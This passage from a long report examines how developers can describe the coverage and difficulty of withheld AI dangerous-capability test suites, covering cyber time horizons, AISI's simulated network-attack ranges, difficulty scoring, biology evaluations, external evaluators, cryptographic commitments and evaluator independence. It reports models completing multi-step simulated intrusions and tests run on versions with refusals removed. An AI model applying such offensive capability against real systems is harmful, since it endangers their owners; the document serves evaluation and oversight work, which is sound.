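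Suppose two developers each report "30 tasks on web exploitation". The first has ten tasks each of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and the second has ten each of 1, 4 and 40 hours. A model with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1 has a 94%, 89% and 80% chance of solving the first developer's 15-, 30- and 60-minute tasks, and an 80%, 50% and 9% chance of solving the second's 1-, 4- and 40-hour tasks. Averaging each developer's three percentages gives the expected scores. The last column is for a model whose horizon is ten times as long.

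| Suite | Human times | Expected score, *h* = 4 hours | Expected score, *h* = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 15, 30 and 60 minutes | 88% | 99% |
| Second developer | 1, 4 and 40 hours | 46% | 79% |

The two suites have the same category and number of tasks, yet the same model scores 88% on the first and 46% on the second. A reader who knows each suite's distribution of task difficulty can also estimate a model's horizon from its score. If the slope is 1, a score of 88% implies a horizon of four hours on the first suite and about 87 hours on the second.

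The calculation depends on accurate human times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that four-fifths of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four-fifths of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR also notes that its contractors lack the background of people who do such work every day, so its times are probably too long for experienced staff. Leaving out failed attempts biases the times downwards, because people who gave up after a day on a hard task do not count towards its length.

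The time a task takes people also explains only part of what makes it hard for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved a third every time and failed another third every time. A different selection of two-hour tasks could therefore have given a quite different result. When METR enlarged its suite, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

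Timing people is expensive, so some researchers estimate completion times instead. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human completion times from models' performance, and also has a language model estimate how long an expert would need for each Cybench challenge. A coverage description that used models' results to set difficulty would be partly circular, since a task would count as hard because models fail it.

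Two 2026 studies apply METR's approach to cyberattacks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that involved ten security professionals. The study put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours when each model could use two million tokens per task.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did the same with its own suite of short, self-contained tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos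 Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

### Levels of expertise and steps through a network

AISI also sorts its tasks by the expertise they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. Expert tasks require up to ten years' experience, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models solved under 9% of the apprentice tasks in 2023 and around half in 2025. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

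These labels are easier for a layperson to understand than a time horizon in hours, and they fit threat models that describe an attacker's training. But four levels are coarse, and the top one has no upper limit, so an expert task could be slightly too hard for a practitioner or too hard for nearly everyone.

The number of tasks at each level matters too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 tasks and gives four models' scores on the expert ones: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. If each model had five attempts per task, as in AISI's April tests, the smallest number of expert tasks that could produce all four percentages is 21 (37 would also work). With 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72, a difference far too small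 to show that either is better.

An expertise label also describes a person working alone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in 2025 its harder challenges were very difficult for both novices and technical users, even with a chatbot and eight hours. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them by using an AI agent, which supplies the skills the challenges still require.

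AISI built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test longer operations. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A model has to explore the network, steal credentials and move between machines until it controls the network, so the range tests whether the model can link the stages of an attack, which separate challenges don't test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps are grouped into nine milestones and that attempts can use up to 100 million tokens.

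*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) summarises the early results. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed per attempt rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over about 18 months of new models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's average combines finished and unfinished attempts, and publishing the number of steps in each attempt would show the difference between them directly.

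Steps aren't equal amounts of work. Twenty hours for 32 steps averages about 38 minutes each, but some may take two minutes and others half a day. Without a time for each step, a reader can't tell whether the 16 steps Opus 4.6 completed were half the work or a small part of it.

A model that gets stuck early also leaves the later steps untested. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is about industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the sections on ordinary office computers, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. A table mapping the range to stages would list industrial control as covered, although the model had barely been tested on it.

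Both ranges are easier than most real targets. They have no active defenders, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms.

### Scores from experts

Irregular wanted to measure difficulty without having people attempt every challenge. In its scoring system, SOLVE, an expert who knows the solution rates four things from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard it is to exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the work takes. A formula combines these ratings into an overall score close to the highest of the four. Irregular calls anything below 4 easy, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 hard, and 9 or above expert.

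To check SOLVE, Irregular scored 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian competition. The scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in the time to first solve, both on logarithmic scales. Those two statistics account for 88% of each other's variation, so SOLVE did nearly as well as any predictor could. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, Irregular chose the challenges itself, and it does not say whether the scorers had already seen how the teams did.

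Irregular lists several weaknesses. Scoring is subjective, so two experts may disagree, and some challenges get scores that seem plainly wrong. The first version covers only challenges where the attacker can read the target's code. How hard a task is for a person may also have little to do with how hard it is for a model.

Outsiders also can't check a difficulty score when the suite is private, and the scorer may work for the company that wrote the tasks. The time a person took on a task is at least based on a real attempt.

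In 2026 Irregular extended the system to cover the wider range of skills in its *CyScenarioBench*, a set of longer attack scenarios. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds scores for reconnaissance, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning. It warns that the combined score may be misleading and recommends looking at the separate ones. This is good advice for anyone publishing difficulty scores, since two challenges might both score 8, one for nearly unreadable code and the other for requiring advanced cryptography. A suite of only the first kind would not test a model's cryptography skills.

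### When a model solves the hardest tasks

Once a model solves the hardest tasks in a suite, the suite can no longer rule out greater ability.

The two invented web exploitation suites show how this happens. When the model's horizon grows from 4 to 40 hours, its expected score on the short suite rises from about 26 of 30 tasks to nearly 30. A reader would see a small improvement on an already good result. The same increase in horizon adds about ten tasks to its expected score on the long suite.

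By the middle of 2026, the best-known cyber suites and METR's broader one had all reached or nearly reached their ceilings.

| Suite | Longest human time | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 24 hours 54 minutes | 1 | Mythos completed every task |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | No more than 30 hours | 31 | Horizons above 16 hours unreliable |
| AISI, short tasks | 12 hours | 6 | Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt |
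| AISI, The Last Ones | About 20 hours (estimate) | 1 | Later Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts |

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

The second and third columns show that a model described as having "completed every task in Cybench" can do 39 tasks that some team finished within eight hours, and one that took a day. Without those columns, a reader might think the model can do anything a professional hacker can.

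AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges, because without the limit success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. This is a reasonable way to compare models over time, and AISI states clearly that it understates what they can do. A developer should not use a horizon measured this way as evidence that a model is safe, since an attacker can pay for more tokens.

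Six tasks are also too few to establish the limit of a model's ability or to show that it reliably succeeds on long tasks. By the reasoning used for BioTIER's small themes, if a model solves all six, we can be 95% confident only that it would solve at least about 61% of similar tasks.

Estimates of a model's time horizon become unstable before the model can solve every task in a suite. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR later put the horizon at about 12 hours, but at just over 7 with the public tasks left out. Most of that drop came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks. The estimate also fell, from 12 hours to 9, when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved. This improved the model's record, but it allowed the fitted curve to drop more steeply.

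METR responded in May 2026 by labelling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October paper on the economics of software, follows that rule and leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend lines. This keeps unreliable measurements out of the trend, but it also excludes the most capable models.

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls for much longer ones, but they are difficult to make. In the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a reply from METR describes a new set of long tasks that models had partly mastered while it was still in development.

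Whether a suite seems to have reached its ceiling can also depend on how difficulty is measured. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks but only about 70% of its expert ones, even with a much larger token limit. The two figures may come from somewhat different sets of tasks. Still, they suggest that some tasks are hard because they need rare knowledge, even if an expert with that knowledge can finish them quickly. The suite would seem to be at its ceiling if a developer published only human times, and well below it if the developer published only levels. Publishing a count for each combination of level and time would avoid both mistakes.

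### Whether difficulty is dangerous to publish

An attacker gains very little from learning that a suite has ten 40-hour tasks. The flaws in competition challenges are planted, so a challenge's difficulty doesn't show where a real company is vulnerable.

Zhang and colleagues went much further and published the tasks, the solutions and the agent program. They argued that similar material was already public and that governments needed evidence anyone could check. They also pointed out that agents in 2024 could not do difficult tasks, an argument that no longer holds. The first two arguments still apply, and they are stronger for a table of times because it gives an attacker no tools.

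The main danger of such a table is that exact times can identify tasks and so compromise the test. A reader who saw a time of 24 hours and 54 minutes in a supposedly secret suite could recognise Cybench's hardest challenge and look up the solution. Developers that adapt public challenges should therefore publish ranges, such as "4 to 8 hours", and merge any single-task cell with another.

Publishing results by difficulty is somewhat riskier, because they show attackers which model to use for which job. But developers already advertise what their models can do, and readers can't judge a claim that a model is unable to do something without knowing at what difficulty it starts to fail.

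### Measuring difficulty in laboratory biology

The time a person takes is a reasonably good measure of difficulty for biology tasks done on a computer, but averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who never finish. Many of the biologists who tried SecureBio's ABC-Bench probably never finished, since their average scores were low.

Human time is a poor measure of difficulty for laboratory work. Much of the time in an experiment is spent waiting for cells to grow, which takes an expert as long as a beginner. Experts and beginners differ in how often their experiments fail and whether they can work out why. In the randomised trial with novices, so few people completed the core tasks that their average time would be almost no guide to how hard the work was for everyone else. The share of a clearly described group who succeed is a better measure, along with the number of attempts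 they needed.

Levels of expertise transfer more easily, and biological threat models already use them. Counting completed steps also works, as long as testers report where people or models got stuck and don't treat the later steps as tested.

Expert scores like SOLVE's could separate physical skill from knowledge, which human completion times don't clearly distinguish. However, publishing the scores step by step would be more hazardous in biology than in cybersecurity. Company networks differ, so a hard step in one simulation may not exist in the next target. The steps for growing a particular pathogen are much the same for everyone, so a list of the ones most people fail at would show an attacker where to get help. Developers could instead publish the number of tasks at each level of expertise across the suite, and give the breakdown by step to vetted reviewers.

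## Letting reviewers see the withheld tasks

Vetted reviewers can read tasks that a developer can't publish, but everyone else has to rely on the reviewers' account. Medical licensing examiners work under a similar constraint. They publish an outline of what the exam covers and keep the questions secret so that candidates can't memorise them. In 2014 they let a group of outside specialists read some of the questions, and the specialists found a gap that the outline doesn't show.

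### Pain questions in a medical licensing exam

Most new doctors in the United States have to pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content* has three separate tables that divide up the first step by organ system, by the doctor's task and by academic discipline. Each entry has a percentage range, such as 7–11% of the questions for the cardiovascular system, 20–25% for diagnosis and 10–20% for pharmacology. Because the tables are separate, a reader can't tell how many of the cardiovascular questions are about drugs. None of the tables has a row for pain, which can come from almost any organ.

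The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, invited pain specialists to review the questions, according to UC Davis Health's *Review of the U.S. Medical Licensing Exam for pain content*. *Scope and Nature of Pain- and Analgesia-Related Content* (Fishman, Carr and colleagues, 2018) reports that twelve experts spent two days at the board's headquarters under its security rules. The staff gave them four randomly selected versions of each step of the exam, 3,728 questions in all. The experts worked in pairs for three three-hour sessions, changing partners each time. They read 1,506 questions, or 40%, at about two minutes per question for each pair.

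They first picked out the 432 questions that contained the word "pain". Of these, 200 mentioned pain without testing any knowledge of it, which left 232, or 15.4% of the questions they had read. The experts sorted these using competencies and topics that pain educators had already published, and a list of public health issues they drew up themselves. A question could go under several headings.

| What the question tests | Questions | Share of the 232 |
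|---|---|---|
| What pain is | 42 | 18% |
| How to recognise and assess it | 205 | 88% |
| How to treat it | 55 | 24% |
| How the patient's circumstances affect treatment | 36 | 16% |

(The percentages come from the paper's chart. Its text gives much lower ones for the three smaller groups, apparently because it divides them by all 1,506 questions.)

Fishman and colleagues thought 15.4% was a reasonable share of the exam for pain, but complained that the questions mostly tested whether a doctor could recognise pain and seldom whether the doctor knew what to do next. Only six of the 232 questions concerned prescription safety and misuse, even though the United States was in an opioid crisis.

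Nobody would expect this from the outline, which currently devotes 29–37% of USMLE Step 2 questions to diagnosis and diagnostic studies, and 26–38% to drugs, other interventions and mixed management. The comparison is loose, because the experts read questions from 2014 and from all three steps. Still, an exam can be fairly balanced overall but very lopsided on one subject, just as the burglary company's difficulty figures looked reasonable until someone separated out the lock tasks.

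The audit had gaps too. A question about opioid addiction that never used the word "pain" would have failed the first screen, so six may be an undercount. The experts also read only part of each version, starting from the first question, and the questions followed the exam's outline. They found no questions on seven of the public health issues on their list, including childbirth and end-of-life care. Fishman and colleagues acknowledge that topics late in the outline may have been in the part the experts didn't reach. A random sample of the same size would have avoided this problem.

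The examiners asked the panel not to publish its ratings of the questions' quality, so readers are told only that the vast majority were good and have to take that on trust. For coverage, readers get counts, which they can dispute and which don't reveal any of the questions.

Specialists who aren't invited to see the withheld questions have less to work with. *Analysis of Oncology and Radiation Therapy Representation* used 2,553 official practice questions to examine how well the same exams cover cancer. Its counts are a good guide to the real exams only if the practice questions have the same mix of topics, which an outsider can't check.

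### Outside testers bring their own tasks

Comparable audits of AI task suites are hard to find. The B3 team will show its 117 tasks to vetted users, and STREAM gives developers credit for an outside attestation, but neither has led to a published count like the pain panel's. Brundage (2026) argues more generally that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

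Usually, though, outside scrutiny means that an independent organisation tests the developer's model with its own tasks. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for such work. The research non-profit Transluce founded and chairs this network of evaluators, according to its *Governance* page. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it meets the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

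Under its principles, SecureBio asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its report if it didn't get enough access. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something hazardous, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

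That last rule would be useful in any coverage description. Readers can judge the conclusion much better if they know that a blacked-out category doesn't change it than if they can see only that something is missing.

SecureBio's reports on two OpenAI models show how the principles work in practice. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited group in June, and summarised the results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

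| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Two, with OpenAI's external biology filters off | Several with the filters off, including one without trained refusals |
| Knowledge tests | 4 | 4 |
| Agent tests | 2 | 3 |
| Questioning by experts | Three biologists, about 22 hours | SecureBio's own experts, using the version without refusals |
| Stated limits | No systematic test of resistance to jailbreaks; many refusals | The launch version refused the DNA screening task and the highest-level planning in a protein design test |

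Access to a model without refusals greatly increased what the tests could cover. GPT-5.5 still had its trained refusals, and two of the three biologists struggled to tell how much it knew about their own areas of virology. It also gave too few answers on ABLE, the protein design test, to support firm conclusions. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals attempted the DNA screening task and set a new high score, an ability SecureBio could not have measured with the launch version.

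SecureBio says more about the scope of individual tests than most developers do. The VCT, for example, deliberately leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, and a separate test covers methods for working with a few especially worrying groups of human viruses. SecureBio admits it doesn't know whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand a determined user. But although it calls the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol "comprehensive", it doesn't set out a full attack chain and show which stages its tests miss.

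Readers also can't learn about gaps in OpenAI's own tests from these reports, which describe access to models but not to OpenAI's task suites. Outside testing adds a second set of hidden tasks that may well cover some of the gaps in the first, but readers can't tell which ones.

It is also not obvious who paid for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio promises to disclose funding, or the lack of it, in every public-facing report. In its summary of this work, it thanks OpenAI for the opportunity but doesn't mention money, though a separate technical report describes the methods in full. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio depends on grants, including a multi-year one from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

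### What the EU's AI Office receives

A regulator can ask for the developer's own tasks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, a confidential report on each of their most capable models.

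The report has to describe the tests and tasks, how the developer scored them, and its elicitation methods. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Developers have to give the public only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

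Random samples are better than examples the developer picks, but five is very few for judging coverage. If the burglary company sent in five random tasks from its original suite of 60, the sample would have an 84% chance of including neither of the two getaway tasks. No sample of any size would include a task on alarms, because the suite has none. The AI Office would do better to ask for the number of tasks at each stage and then use the samples to check that the labels are accurate.

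The Code also doesn't require the AI Office to publish its conclusions about a developer's tests. Giving the AI Office a confidential report may lead to better testing, but it doesn't help outsiders find out whether a test suite has a gap.

The Code also calls for developers to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, but it is vague about how much access is enough. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

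### Proving facts about hidden tasks

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust reviewers. The basic tool is a commitment, which *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares to a locked box. The developer puts a task in the box and hands the box over. The developer can't change the task after that, and nobody else can read it unless the developer later supplies the key.

In practice the box is a string of characters that a program calculates from the task and a random number, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains. An attacker could check guesses against Bricman's published hashes, but can't check them against the box if the random number is long and kept secret.

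If the burglary company published 60 commitments before testing a model, it could not later drop the tasks that gave embarrassing results without leaving some commitments unaccounted for. It could also prove facts about the tasks without revealing them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests publishing a hash of a private test set together with separate proofs of facts about it. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone has done a calculation correctly on hidden data. Reviewers need such facts because a score on a completely unknown test is, in the paper's words, "information-free in a vacuum".

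| Claim about the burglary suite | Can the company prove it without showing the tasks? |
|---|---|
| It has 60 entries | Yes |
| It hasn't changed since March | Yes |
| No two entries are identical | Yes |
| 28 entries have the label "locks" | Yes, if the company committed to the labels too |
| Those 28 tasks really are about locks | No |
| None of the tasks is a rewording of another | No |
| The categories cover the whole threat | No |

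A computer can check the first four claims by counting or comparing symbols, but the fifth depends on what a task means. For example, a task that asks how to leave through a back door that has locked itself might belong under "getting in", because it concerns locks, or under "leaving". The proof can only certify a calculation, and no formula determines which category is right, so the company can prove only that it attached a particular label.

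A developer could have a language model sort the withheld tasks and prove that it ran the model honestly. Rajore and colleagues point out that any check that can be written as a function can run on hidden data. But the proof would show only that this model chose these labels. Someone would still have to judge whether the labels are right, and a developer that knew which model would do the sorting could word its tasks to influence the labels.

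So somebody has to read at least some of the tasks. Rajore and colleagues combine commitments with random sampling. The auditor picks some of the committed tasks at random, the owner supplies the keys to open them, and the auditor judges them. The commitments stop the owner from swapping in better tasks after learning which ones the auditor picked. If fewer than 95% of the tasks in a large suite were good, an auditor who opened 100 at random would find nothing wrong at most 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

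Sampling saves less work when the suite is small. If six of the burglary company's 60 tasks were in the wrong category, an auditor who read ten would miss all six 32% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read 23, and might as well read all 60. The auditor also couldn't discover that the alarms category was empty by reading tasks, no matter how many they read.

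Hardware can also help when outside evaluators don't want developers to see their tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that results are hard to fully trust without such protection. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial using a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. Google DeepMind put in the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, put in prompts that no model had processed, including some on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither side was supposed to see the other's material.

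The protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't have all of it inspected but agreed to go ahead. Google also owned the model and the cloud, and its services verified that the enclave was running the right software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to work on them. They found that the main obstacle was the human effort of reviewing code and agreeing on legal terms, since the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost.

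An enclave like this would let SecureBio test a model without revealing the test tasks to the developer. It would not show the public, or anyone else, whether those tasks covered the threat.

### Independence, access and time

Reviewers may be too close to the companies they review. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. One member's chief executive is a former OpenAI adviser. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identifies apparent loopholes in AEF-1. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has an incentive to be lenient, which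 disclosure cannot remove.

The last point seems to me the most serious, because it applies even to people with no financial ties. The pain specialists also needed an invitation.

But they published counts, so a reader who suspects them of flattering their hosts, or of wanting more questions about pain, can check the counts.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) set out stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these terms, companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. The letter also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Having several organisations would especially help with coverage, since one may notice a stage that another overlooks.

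Other proposals try to separate the money from the company under review. Tech Policy Press published a plan for AI companies to pay into a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Because the Forum is the companies' own industry body, they would also have to give up control over who gets the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors, because companies currently choose their own. With only a common fund, reviewers could still hope the company would invite them back. That hope would largely disappear if an outside body assigned the reviewers and companies had to let them in.

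The conditions of access can affect what reviewers say. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't know what it would have contained without that requirement. SecureBio has a better rule, which lets developers identify confidential information but not remove bad results.

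Some conditions on reading hazardous tasks are reasonable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists company-managed devices, activity logs and escorted access, among others. It also warns that too much control over evaluators' notes can damage their independence. Even the pain panel's ratings went through the examiners' staff before its leaders could analyse them. A simple safeguard would be to agree on the table of counts in advance and publish it blank, so that a developer could not quietly drop an unfavourable row.

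The objection about time is the easiest to answer, because task suites last longer than models. Eight days with a new model is very short, and the pain audit took more than three years to reach print, by which time most AI models are obsolete. But developers and evaluators have used versions of the VCT since 2025, so one careful audit of it could have served many reports.

Reading the tasks needn't take long either. At the pain panel's pace, six pairs of experts could read all 1,010 B3 prompts in about six hours. Agent tasks would take longer, and so would deciding whether a task tests the real obstacle, but the work would still take days rather than months. The auditors could then publish their counts with a commitment to the exact suite they had read. For each later model report, the developer would only have to prove that it had used the same tasks, and the auditors would need to return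 only when the suite or the threat model changed.
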